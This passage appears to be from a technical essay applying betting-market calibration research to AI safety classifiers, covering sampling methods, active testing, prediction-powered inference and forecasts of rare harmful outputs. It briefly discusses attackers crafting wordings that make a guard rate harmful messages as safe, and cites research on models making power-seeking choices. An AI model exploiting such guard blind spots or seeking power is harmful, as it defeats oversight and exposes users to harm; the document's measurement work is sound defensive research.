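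This works only if a given score means the same thing wherever it appears. Kalshi prices didn't meet that condition, because prices for politics were too close to 50% and late prices for weather were too far from it. In a newer version of the study, based on 353 million trades, Le estimates that about half of the raw variation in these slopes is noise. The remaining variation would still be too large for a single correction to work across the whole market.

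### How compound bets separate the two

Prices for bets on a single horse can't show whether bettors like risk or misjudge chances, because an economist can fit any pattern of returns exactly with either a value curve U or a curve of misjudged probabilities. To tell the two explanations apart, Snowberg and Wolfers fitted each curve to bets on single winners and then used it to predict the prices of compound bets. Their data covered all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001.

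One such bet is the exacta, which pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. Bets to win on a horse at 4/1 and on another at 9/1 both lose about 18% on average, so bettors misjudge the two equally. The odds correspond to perceived chances of 20% and 10%. If the 4/1 horse wins, the 9/1 horse's chance of coming second is its share of the remaining probability, 0.1/0.8 = 12.5%. A bettor who judges the stages one at a time therefore gives the exacta a chance of 0.2 × 0.125 = 2.5%, or odds of 39/1. For the reverse order, the chance is 0.1 × 0.2/0.9 = 2.2%, or 44/1. The average odds in the data were the same, 39/1 and 44/1.

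A bettor who likes risk cares only about the final gamble, so a bet at about 40/1 is a longshot to them whether it involves one horse or two. They would accept the poor return that single horses at 40/1 offer, and the exacta's odds would therefore be shorter than 39/1.

| Compound bet | Bets compared | Average error, liking for risk | Average error, misjudgment | Share of bets where misjudgment was closer |
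|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta (first two in order) | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella (first two in either order) | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta (first three in order) | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The misjudgment theory predicted prices better for all three bets, though its errors are large and neither theory explains the prices of the longest-odds combinations. The results hardly changed when Snowberg and Wolfers measured how often each kind of horse came second instead of calculating it from the odds.

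In a second, more decisive test, Snowberg and Wolfers combined exacta and quinella odds to predict which of the first two horses had won. The predictions based on misjudgment were positively related to the results, while those based on a liking for risk were negatively related.

The test favors misjudgment only if bettors judge each stage of the exacta separately. A bettor who misjudged the exacta's overall chance in one step would produce the same prices as a risk-lover. Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge this. They also note that, by the same logic, the test counts against any other theory that explains the prices of single bets and assumes that people treat a compound bet as one gamble with the same overall chance. They include differing beliefs, protection against insiders and limited arbitrage among these theories.

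### Differing beliefs

In 1977, Mukhtar Ali showed that a bias can arise even if bettors don't like risk and the typical bettor is right. At most racetracks, winning bettors share all the money staked, so a horse's price is its share of the money. Suppose everyone stakes the same amount on whichever horse seems underpriced. If the favorite's price is 90%, then 90% of bettors think its chance is above 90%. The median bettor is one of them, so the median belief is also above 90%. In an example that Ottaviani and Sørensen use, the median belief would be 96.9%. If the median bettor is right, the favorite is underpriced.

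The result depends on that condition and on how much people stake. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the price equals the average belief when beliefs are spread symmetrically and traders choose their stakes to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. Their own model of Kalshi, in which each trader buys one standard-sized contract, did not fit the data when beliefs were assumed to differ but be unbiased. It predicted that traders who post offers would make their largest percentage profits on cheap contracts, but these traders lost money on them. Bürgi and colleagues acknowledge that this prediction comes from assuming that people disagree as much about a 1% event as about a 50% one, which seems unlikely.

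The nearest counterpart in AI is an ensemble, a group of classifiers whose scores a developer averages. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, see independent evidence and each arrive at 90%. Each one's evidence favors the outcome by 9 to 1, so together the evidence favors it by 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. The average of the two forecasts is still 90%. A third such forecaster would raise the justified probability to 99.9% without changing the average.

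An averaged ensemble could be underconfident even if each member is calibrated, because the members may have different evidence. But if two forecasters both give 90% based on the same evidence, the correct combined forecast is also 90%. Guards that classify the same message and were trained on similar data probably share most of their evidence, so multiplying their odds would make the combined prediction overconfident.

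Making averaged forecasts more extreme has had mixed results in studies of language models as forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) averaged ten forecasts per question, then applied Platt scaling, which can make averaged forecasts more extreme. With this scaling, it performed as well as superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log-odds of averaged forecasts by √3, which turns 90% into 97.8%. This made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Developers therefore can't assume that an average is too close to 50%, and have to measure how much evidence the ensemble's members share.

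### Bettors who can't see each other's information

Ottaviani and Sørensen's own explanation, from 2006, concerns bettors who have private information and bet at the last minute. Suppose two horses seem equally good to the public, and each informed bettor has a 75% chance of backing the winner. With very many such bettors, the winner attracts 75% of their money. Anyone who saw the final split would know for certain which horse would win, because the losing horse would have attracted only 25%. But the betting has closed by then, so the price stays at 75%.

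The same split is stronger evidence when it comes from more bettors. The favorite has a 90% chance of winning if four informed bettors split three to one and a 99.998% chance if twenty split fifteen to five, but the price is 75% in both cases. The theory predicts that the bias grows with the number of informed bettors. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the bias on Polymarket was strongest where earlier trading had been heaviest, which they note is consistent with a later version of the model.

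According to *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, the explanation depends crucially on bettors not knowing the final odds. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi see prices the whole time and can respond to them, so this mechanism should be much weaker there than at a racetrack.

The likely counterpart is a system that treats the share of classifiers voting "harmful" as the probability of harm. If 15 of 20 classifiers label a message harmful, the probability that it is harmful would be 75% only by coincidence. If each classifier was right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the message would almost certainly be harmful, at least where harmful and harmless messages are equally common. If all 20 made the same mistakes, their combined vote would be no more accurate than a single classifier.

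### Protection against insiders

Many bets are placed with a bookmaker who sets the odds, not in a shared pool. Hyun Song Shin argued in 1991 and 1992 that bookmakers shorten the odds to protect themselves from insiders who know the winner. A successful insider bet costs the bookmaker far more on a longshot than on a favorite, so bookmakers shorten the odds on longshots the most.

Ottaviani and Sørensen give a simplified version with a single bookmaker. If a horse has a true chance q of winning and insiders hold a share z of the money, the bookmaker charges √(q/(1−z)) for a bet that pays 1. With z at 5%, a bet on a horse with a 90% chance loses 7.5% on average, and a bet on one with a 10% chance loses 69%. Without insiders, these losses would still be 5% and 68%. Nearly all of the bias in this version comes from the bookmaker's monopoly and from bettors whose beliefs are spread evenly from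 0 to 100%. Competition would remove it, because every price would have the same markup.

The bias persists among online bookmakers even though they compete. Whelan, who co-wrote the Kalshi study, argues that theories built for racetrack pools can't explain this. His alternative explanation combines disagreement among gamblers with risk aversion among bookmakers.

Polymarket has no bookmaker, but anyone who posts an offer could lose to someone with better information. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe checked whether prices dropped soon after a buyer's offer was accepted, as they should have if sellers of longshots were exploiting outdated offers. Among purchases they could follow throughout, the tokens were instead worth about 5% more after five minutes and 7% more after a day. The buyers' 36% loss came only when the contracts settled. This doesn't rule out informed sellers, because the later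 prices could also have been too high.

Attackers are the counterpart of insiders because they know whether their request is harmful and choose how to word it. Bookmakers change their odds to protect themselves from insiders, but a guard's scores stay the same until somebody retrains or recalibrates it. Suppose a guard scores 900,000 messages as 99.9% safe and is well calibrated at that score, so 900 of them are harmful. If attackers find a wording that reaches this score and send 900 more harmful messages, the failure rate roughly doubles to about 0.2%. Attackers therefore make a guard overconfident that messages are safe, whereas insiders cause bookmakers to underpay on longshots.

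### Fees and money tied up until settlement

Even bettors who know the true chances may stop betting before they have corrected the price. Rufus Isaacs pointed out in 1953 that a large bet in a shared pool worsens its own odds. Suppose the public has bet $50 on each of two horses, and an expert knows that one has a 75% chance of winning. The expert maximizes expected profit by betting $36.60, which raises that horse's price only to 63.4%.

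William Hurley and Lawrence McDonough showed in 1995 that the track's fee has a similar effect even when many experts compete. If the track keeps 15% of the pool, experts stop betting on a horse with an 80% chance once its price reaches 0.8 × 0.85 = 68%, because they then only break even. Bets on the other horse lose 47% on average. Without the fee, the experts would remove the bias.

A long wait for settlement can also lower the prices of favorites, because the buyer of a 95-cent contract ties up 95 cents while the seller ties up only 5. But the Kalshi prices that Bürgi and colleagues studied were at most ten days from closing, and at 5% interest, a ten-day wait accounts for only about 0.13 cents. Contracts at 95 cents were underpriced by about 1.5 cents, so the wait can explain very little of the underpricing.

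Bürgi and colleagues suggest other reasons traders haven't corrected the prices. People who posted offers for contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33%. Most Kalshi markets were also too small to interest professional investors, and few people may have known about the bias.

The explanation based on tied-up money doesn't apply to classifiers, because assigning a score doesn't tie up any money. Developers can also correct the scores without first finding a profitable trade.

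### What the Polymarket tests weaken

Polymarket's records let Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe test some of these explanations by comparing markets and accounts. The table shows returns on longshots.

| Condition | Return by contract | Return by dollars |
|---|---|---|
| No reported fee | −5.2% | −20.8% |
| Reported fee | −13.0% | 10.0% |
| Shared collateral | −7.8% | −25.8% |
| No shared collateral | −5.9% | −9.8% |

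Longshots lost money in markets without reported fees, so fees can't be the whole explanation. But the dollar-weighted average loss is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and whether losses are larger in markets with fees depends on which of the two averages is used.

Shared collateral lets traders sell overpriced longshots with less money. In a race with three candidates, creating a pair of "Yes" and "No" tokens for each normally takes three dollars. With shared collateral, one dollar is enough for a "Yes" token on each candidate, because exactly one of them will win. If a shortage of cash kept traders from correcting prices, longshot losses should be smaller in events with shared collateral, but they were larger. The comparison is between different events, so it doesn't show that sharing collateral causes losses.

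Inexperience doesn't fully explain the bias either. All five experience groups had statistically significant losses on longshots. More experienced accounts generally lost less, but much of the difference came from buying in different markets or at different prices. The most experienced accounts did only 0.83 percentage points better than others who bought in the same market, in the same week and at nearly the same price. These results weaken the idea that only beginners misjudge the odds, but are consistent with almost everyone misjudging them.

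Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also see no support for the idea that a stable group of risk-lovers sustains the bias. Some accounts do seem to have a lasting taste for longshots. Of the tenth of accounts that bought longshots most heavily, 30% were in the top tenth again six months later, compared with the 10% expected by chance. But these accounts earned about the same return on longshots as everyone else. The similar returns are weaker evidence against a liking for risk than they first appear, because if risk-lovers push up the price of a longshot, everyone who buys at that price loses at the same rate. Stronger evidence is that the group made only about a quarter of longshot purchases by dollar value, so most of the demand came from other accounts.

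Several explanations remain possible after the tests, including differing beliefs, better-informed sellers and the enjoyment of having a stake in an event. The data do not directly measure what traders believed, knew or enjoyed.

### Language models forecasting market questions

Language models can forecast the same kinds of events that people bet on, which allows a closer comparison between markets and AI. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi. Five models each answered a sample of 300 questions that were settled after the models' training data ended. For each question, the models received the text and its settlement rules, then gave a yes-or-no answer and a numerical confidence.

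| Model | Error rate when confidence was above 90% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (extended reasoning) | 27.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.4% |

A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time in this range, so all five were overconfident. The groups are small, but even with only 100 such forecasts, an error rate of 28% would have a 95% interval of about 19% to 38%. Market prices show the opposite bias, since favorites lose slightly less often than their prices imply. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Nel doesn't report market prices for the same questions and many market purchases above 90 cents come late, when traders have seen most of the relevant news.

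Nel's ECE figures, from 0.120 to 0.395, are less reliable than the error rates in the table. Nel asked for the probability of "yes" and scored the numbers that way. But GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to only 69 of the 300 questions and gave a number above 50% on 299. It evidently gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the scoring treated many confident "no" answers as confident forecasts of "yes". The error rates avoid most of this problem because they compare the chosen answer with the outcome.

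Other studies of forecasting by language models don't all point toward overconfidence:

- In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), every model was overconfident about yes-or-no questions and dates, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.
- A model in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems and solved 10%. Only one of its forecasts was at 90% or above, and it was wrong.
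- *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the average forecasts of seven models for soccer matches, though few matches have near-certain results.
- In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models that received market prices and other sources tended to give lower probabilities than the market to outcomes it considered almost certain.

The last result covers only outcomes that occurred, and a calibrated forecaster would also look too cautious on those. But it shows that, near certainty, models can give less extreme probabilities than a market when they have the market's price and more evidence.

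Information may explain part of the difference, but the average forecast in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) had about twice the Brier score of prices on Manifold, another prediction market, even when the prices dated from the end of the models' training data. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) improved a small model's calibration by training it on about 2,100 forecasting questions, which lowered its ECE from 0.185 to 0.128 without the market price and from 0.099 to 0.065 with it.

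These errors are averages, so they may hide miscalibration near certainty. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it also measures calibration by ECE, and its 287 questions are too few to test whether predictions made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

### What developers can borrow from betting research

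The favorite-longshot bias gives no reason to expect a safety classifier to be underconfident near certainty. The market's errors come from traders' beliefs, stakes and costs, while a classifier's come from its training data, its loss function and attackers. Even the most similar mechanisms can have different effects on confidence. Averaging can make an ensemble underconfident, attackers can make a classifier overconfident when it labels messages safe, and a monotone distortion of the probabilities can cause either error.

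The explanations are still useful as hypotheses. If a guard's only problem is a monotone distortion, the same correction should work for every kind of input, such as chatbot messages and agent logs. A developer can check this by fitting a separate slope for each kind, as Le did for politics and weather. If averaging is the problem, an ensemble's near-certain predictions should be wrong less often than their stated probabilities imply, and this gap should be larger when the ensemble's members learned from different data. If attackers are the problem, errors should be more frequent at the safe scores attackers can reach, while scores on ordinary traffic stay calibrated.

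Snowberg and Wolfers's method could also help a developer choose between two corrections that fit a guard's scores on single messages equally well. The developer could use each correction to predict how often whole conversations contain something harmful, then label a sample of conversations to see which prediction is closer. Because messages in a conversation are related, the developer would need the probability that each message is harmful given the ones before it, just as calculating the odds of an exacta requires the probability that one horse finishes second given that another has won.

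## Finding rare failures with fewer labels

Suppose a guard model's predictions at 99.9% confidence are right 99.9% of the time. A tester who labels 3,000 of them at random will find about three failures, so nearly all the labels go to correct predictions. Testers can find more failures with the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where failures are more likely, as long as they correct for this when estimating the failure rate. For failures too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, they can try to extrapolate the rate.

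### Sampling suspicious cases more often

If the guard from the opening section is calibrated, 900 of the 900,000 messages it rates as 99.9% safe are harmful. In a random sample of 3,000 of these messages, each label represents 300 messages, so the estimated number of failures is always a multiple of 300. Its standard error is about 520.

The guard's own score is no help in finding the failures, because it is nearly the same for all 900,000 messages. The tester needs a second signal, such as another classifier, reports from users or disagreement between guards. Suppose a second classifier flags 9,000 of the messages, and these include 720 of the 900 failures. Stratified sampling uses this signal in four steps:

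1. Divide the messages into groups, called strata. Here these are the flagged and the unflagged messages.
2. Choose a number of labels for each stratum, and pick messages at random within it.
3. Weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. If 500 of 9,000 messages get a label, each one stands for 18.
4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the total number of messages.

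| Stratum | Messages | Failures | Labels | Weight of each label | Failures found, on average | Estimated failures, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 720 | 500 | 18 | 40 | 720 |
| Unflagged | 891,000 | 180 | 2,500 | 356 | 0.5 | 180 |

The estimate is right on average, and its standard error falls to about 270. Random sampling would need about 10,600 labels to match that precision. If the second classifier had flagged 95% of the failures instead of 80%, the same 3,000 labels would give an estimate as precise as one from about 27,000 random labels.

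The second classifier doesn't have to be calibrated or even good. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about a model's stated confidence, which it uses only to divide cases into strata. The estimate is valid because sampling within each stratum is random, so a poor signal only reduces the number of labels saved.

Targeted labels are much more useful for refuting a claim than for confirming one. If the 99.9% claim is true, at most about 900 of the 9,000 flagged messages, or 10%, can be failures. Suppose the guard is right only 99% of the time and 40% of the flagged messages are harmful. A tester who labels 30 flagged messages and rejects the claim after seven or more failures has a 98% chance of catching the error, and at most a 3% chance of rejecting a true claim. The earlier test needed 299 random labels. But to confirm the claim, the tester also has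 to rule out failures among the unflagged messages. Even if the tester labels 2,500 unflagged messages and finds no failures, about 1,070 of the unflagged messages could still be harmful, which is more than the 900 allowed under the claim.

Importance sampling extends the idea by giving each message its own probability of selection. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows that the best selection probability is proportional to the square root of the prediction's expected squared error. For a message that the guard calls safe, that is roughly the square root of the probability that it is harmful. In the example, 8% of flagged messages and 0.02% of unflagged ones are harmful, a ratio of about 400, so the tester should pick flagged messages at about 20 times the rate of unflagged ones. The split of 500 flagged and 2,500 unflagged messages does this,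 with most labels still going to unflagged messages because there are so many more of them.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system Pinterest already uses to produce daily estimates with confidence intervals. Machine learning guides which content is sampled, and a language model labels the sample. But targeted sampling can only find failures that are in the data. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers aimed to review 25 transcripts that an automated scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not for each benchmark. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanners catch had wide intervals.

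### When one label dominates the estimate

To find more failures, a tester might label 2,900 flagged messages and only 100 unflagged ones. Each labeled unflagged message then represents 8,910 messages. In 98% of such tests, none of the 100 is harmful, and the estimate of about 720 failures is too low. In the other 2%, the tester finds one harmful message, which alone accounts for 93% of an estimate of about 9,630 failures. The guard then appears to be wrong 1.07% of the time, over ten times its true error rate.

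The estimate is still right on average, but its standard error is about 1,270, more than twice that of random sampling. The tester can't discard the failure found in the unflagged stratum, because the estimate would then always leave that stratum out. The tester should label more unflagged messages instead.

It is better to prevent the problem by mixing in some random sampling, as Li and colleagues recommend. If half of the 3,000 labels follow the tester's plan and half are spread evenly over all the messages, each labeled unflagged message represents about 580 messages instead of 8,910, and the standard error falls to about 330. Li and colleagues estimate the best mixture from data and add protection in case that estimate is wrong. In their example using survey data on approval of a presidential candidate, a model trained on too little data produced poor uncertainty scores, and sampling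 by those scores was less accurate than random sampling.

### Active testing

Active testing chooses cases to label one at a time, using the labels collected so far. In *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021), a second model, called a surrogate, predicts the correct labels. The tester uses these predictions to estimate the classifier's loss on each unlabeled case, then picks a case at random, with a higher chance for cases with higher estimated loss. After labeling it, the tester may retrain the surrogate. Weights again correct for the unequal chances of selection.

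On image classifiers, this gave the same precision as random sampling with about a quarter of the labels on simpler datasets and half on a harder one. The choice of surrogate mattered a lot. When Kossen and colleagues chose cases using a standard neural network's own uncertainty, they did worse than random sampling. The network underestimated its loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude, so the method rarely picked them. A group of separately trained networks exposed most of these mistakes. On another dataset, the best surrogate was a random forest, a quite different kind of model. It helped because it made different mistakes, so it didn't need to be more accurate. This suggests using a second classifier, from another model family and trained on other data, to choose which of a guard's near-certain predictions to label.

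To measure accuracy, Kossen and colleagues pick cases in proportion to the estimated chance of a mistake, not its square root. In the example above, that would make each flagged message 400 times as likely to be picked as an unflagged one, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from labeling messages at random. They also set a minimum chance of selection for every case, which limits how large the weights can get.

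Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation the method needs by using a surrogate that learns from a few labeled examples in its prompt and is never retrained. Of the tasks they tested, detecting hate speech is the closest to what a safety classifier does. Estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling.

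Active testing gave poor estimates when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as both surrogate and target on a set of movie reviews. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the recorded labels were wrong in the 45 reviews where the model had given that label less than a 0.7% chance. Active testing oversamples apparent confident mistakes, so it also picks up label errors, which the weights then multiply. A tester who uses it on a guard's safe tail should have someone recheck every failure.

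### Prediction-powered inference

A tester can also use a cheap judge to label everything and a small set of human labels to correct the judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

estimate = average prediction on unlabeled cases + average of (label − prediction) on labeled cases

The second term removes the judge's bias. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(Var(prediction − label)/n + Var(prediction)/N), where n is the number of labeled cases and N the number of unlabeled ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about the judge's accuracy, but the basic version of their method requires that the labeled and unlabeled cases come from the same distribution and that the judge has not learned from the labeled cases. The formula also uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable when the labeled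 sample contains only a few failures.

When failures are rare, the correction can give a less precise estimate than the labels alone. Suppose the second classifier from the example acts as the judge, and the tester labels 3,000 messages at random. The judge flags 1% of messages as harmful, but only 0.1% are. The correction removes this error on average, but the false alarms add so much noise that the standard error is 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.06 using the labels alone.

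*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by multiplying the judge's predictions by a factor λ, chosen from the data. Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased judge. In the example, the best λ is about 0.08 and reduces the variance by only 6%, compared with 72% for stratified sampling with the same classifier. *PPI++* would reduce the variance by 64% with a judge that flagged only 900 messages and was right about 720 of them. But if the messages to label are chosen at random, the tester still finds only about three failures, however well the predictions are used.

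*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) combines the two ideas by collecting labels mainly where the model is uncertain and relying on its predictions where it is confident. In some experiments, this reduced the number of labels needed by over 80%. For checking near-certain predictions, the uncertainty estimate has to come from a different model, because the guard's own confidence is what is being tested.

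Researchers have started to apply these methods to AI safety. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests five ways of estimating how often an AI assistant's behavior is risky, using 568 conversations and a language model as the judge. But about 52.5% of those conversations are risky, so the test gives little evidence of how well the methods estimate failures that occur once in a thousand cases.

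### Extrapolating from observed scores

Measuring a failure rate of one in a million by sampling requires an enormous number of cases. Extrapolation instead estimates the rate from near misses. Suppose a tester has 1,000 messages known to be harmful. The guard gives ten of them log-odds of harm below −1, and one of those ten scores below −4. The share of harmful messages scoring below a threshold therefore falls tenfold when the threshold drops by 3. If that trend continues, about 1 in 9,000 harmful messages will score below −6.9, where the guard is at least 99.9% sure that a message is safe.

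If a million messages include 10,000 harmful ones, about one of these would then fall in the safe tail, far fewer than the 900 expected at 99.9% confidence, so the guard would be underconfident there. This forecast depends on extending a straight line, fitted to a handful of scores, into a range with no data.

Extreme-value theory gives a reason to expect such regularity. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. But a sample of 1,000 may not reach far enough into the tail for the pattern to hold.

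### From small tests to deployment scale

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this theory to forecast harmful outputs from language models. It starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a given behavior in response. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 may look safe in a single test, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%.

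The method measures this probability, p, for every test query and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p). It then plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fits a straight line to these points. Extending the line predicts the probabilities for rarer queries. If the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%, the line predicts about 0.56% for the worst in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

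Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among all queries, the share of queries above a set probability, and the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each query once. This last chance can be large even when every query looks safe. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one is 39%.

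For misuse, they generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested several Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make each forecast and compared it with the results on up to 90,000 other queries, or up to 500,000 simulated queries for the third quantity. The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

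| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

These factors come from average errors on a logarithmic scale. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% were off by more than that. Underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error, made up 34% of the method's forecasts and 72% of the baseline's. The method also worked for misaligned choices, such as seeking power in multiple-choice scenarios, where its forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

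Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specified harmful text, because that takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers and searched them for a keyword. In that test, 75% of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half.

These quantities measure how often a model produces harmful text, not how often a guard's labels are wrong. A guard that reads out its probabilities also gives a message the same label every time, so repeating the test adds no information. The nearest equivalent is to extrapolate from the guard's scores on known harmful messages, as in the example above, but turning the result into an error rate for "99.9% safe" also requires knowing how many harmful messages real traffic contains.

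### The probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the narrower problem of estimating how likely a random input is to make a small language model choose a particular token. They picked tokens whose probabilities they already knew, from running about 4.3 billion inputs, to be between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be likely to find even one example.

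Two of the paper's methods use importance sampling. They generate inputs that favor the target token, then weight each input by how likely it was in the original distribution. Two others extrapolate from the model's internal activations without finding any input that produces the token. The better of these two methods divides the activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works only if the two parts are independent.

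Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behavior. Their example is a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

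The inputs in these experiments were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the "failure" was a single output token, so no person had to judge whether an output was harmful. The experiments were limited by computing rather than labels. The methods estimate how often an output occurs under a specified distribution of inputs. For a guard, they could estimate how often it answers "safe", but not how often that answer is wrong.

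Parulekar and Liu (2026) found problems with both approaches in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest outputs and returns zero, while recombining activations tends to overestimate because the parts are not independent. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their own method breaks a rare event into more likely steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. This method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but recombining activations did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit.

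Other researchers have moved from single tokens to whole answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift computing toward partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from an altered model that fails more often. It warns that if the altered model seldom produces some of the original model's kinds of failure, those failures get extremely large weights. The single unflagged failure that stood for 8,910 messages is an example of the same problem.

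### How often and how severe

As the opening section explained, tail calibration in weather forecasting has two requirements: extremes should occur as often, and be as severe, as the forecasts imply. Allen and colleagues express the first as a ratio for a high threshold t:

(share of days with rain above t) / (average forecast probability of rain above t) ≈ 1

If forecasts for 1,000 days give an average 2% chance of more than 50 mm of rain, there should be about 20 such days. If there are 30, the ratio of observed to expected days is 1.5, and the forecasts understate the chance of extreme rain. The severity requirement applies only to the days that exceed 50 mm. If each forecast gives a 50% chance that rain stays below 60 mm once it exceeds 50 mm, about half of those days should have less than 60 mm.

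Neither requirement is enough without the other. A forecaster who gives every extreme a tenth of its true probability can still be exactly right about how large extremes are when they occur. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster who gets the overall frequency right but issues the alarming forecasts on the wrong days, and so underestimates the extremes that do occur. In their formal definition, the threshold rises toward the largest possible outcome. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, use a fixed threshold instead, since any real test needs one.

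For a guard, only occurrence applies, so the ratio is the number of failures among near-certain predictions divided by the number that the stated probabilities imply. With 900,000 messages rated 99.9% safe, the denominator is 900, and the numerator can be a weighted estimate from a stratified sample. The tester must calculate the ratio within the near-certain group, because over all traffic a useless classifier that gives every message the average rate of harm would also get a ratio of 1. Severity would matter again if annotators graded how harmful each missed message was and the guard predicted those grades.

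Wessel and colleagues also tried to train models for tail calibration, using forecasts of wind speed in the UK. Three types of model, from simple formulas to generative neural networks, all gave unreliable forecasts of extreme winds, so using a more flexible model did not fix the problem. Adding a penalty for miscalibration above the threshold to the training loss improved forecasts of extreme winds but worsened forecasts of ordinary winds.

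### Failures unlike those already seen

Extrapolation assumes that unseen failures are more extreme versions of the ones in the test. In the earlier example, the scores of 1,000 harmful messages implied one failure in the safe tail. If 1% of the 10,000 harmful messages in real traffic use a new wording that the guard rates 99.9% safe, the tail contains about 101 failures. Extrapolating from a test set without that wording can't predict these failures, because the messages don't get the intermediate scores that the line depends on. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study changes between test and deployment, and that attackers may adapt.

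A blind spot shared by the guard and the second classifier does less damage to stratified sampling. The shared mistakes end up among the unflagged messages, where annotators can still find them by labeling a random sample. The estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased, provided that the annotators don't have the same blind spot and the sample comes from current traffic.

Jones and colleagues reply that past queries should be representative of future ones for many kinds of risk, and that a developer can keep updating the forecast with live traffic. They add that searching deliberately for failures can also miss a behavior, by exploring the wrong kind of attack. This is a good defense of forecasts about ordinary use, where the main change is from thousands of queries to billions. It is weaker for forecasts about attackers, who can change their methods faster than a developer can collect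 labels. So a forecast of many failures is a good reason to delay a release, but a forecast of almost none is reassuring only to the extent that the test covered a wide range of attacks.

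## Correcting extreme scores and acting on them

If a guard's 99.9% predictions are right only 99% of the time, its developer can recalibrate the scores, change how the application uses them, or both. The common recalibration methods can all reduce average errors, but they behave very differently near certainty, where there are few failures to fit them to.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every prediction by one number, the temperature T:

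corrected log-odds = original log-odds / T

A temperature above 1 moves all scores toward 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it.

| Original confidence | With T = 1.5 | With T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

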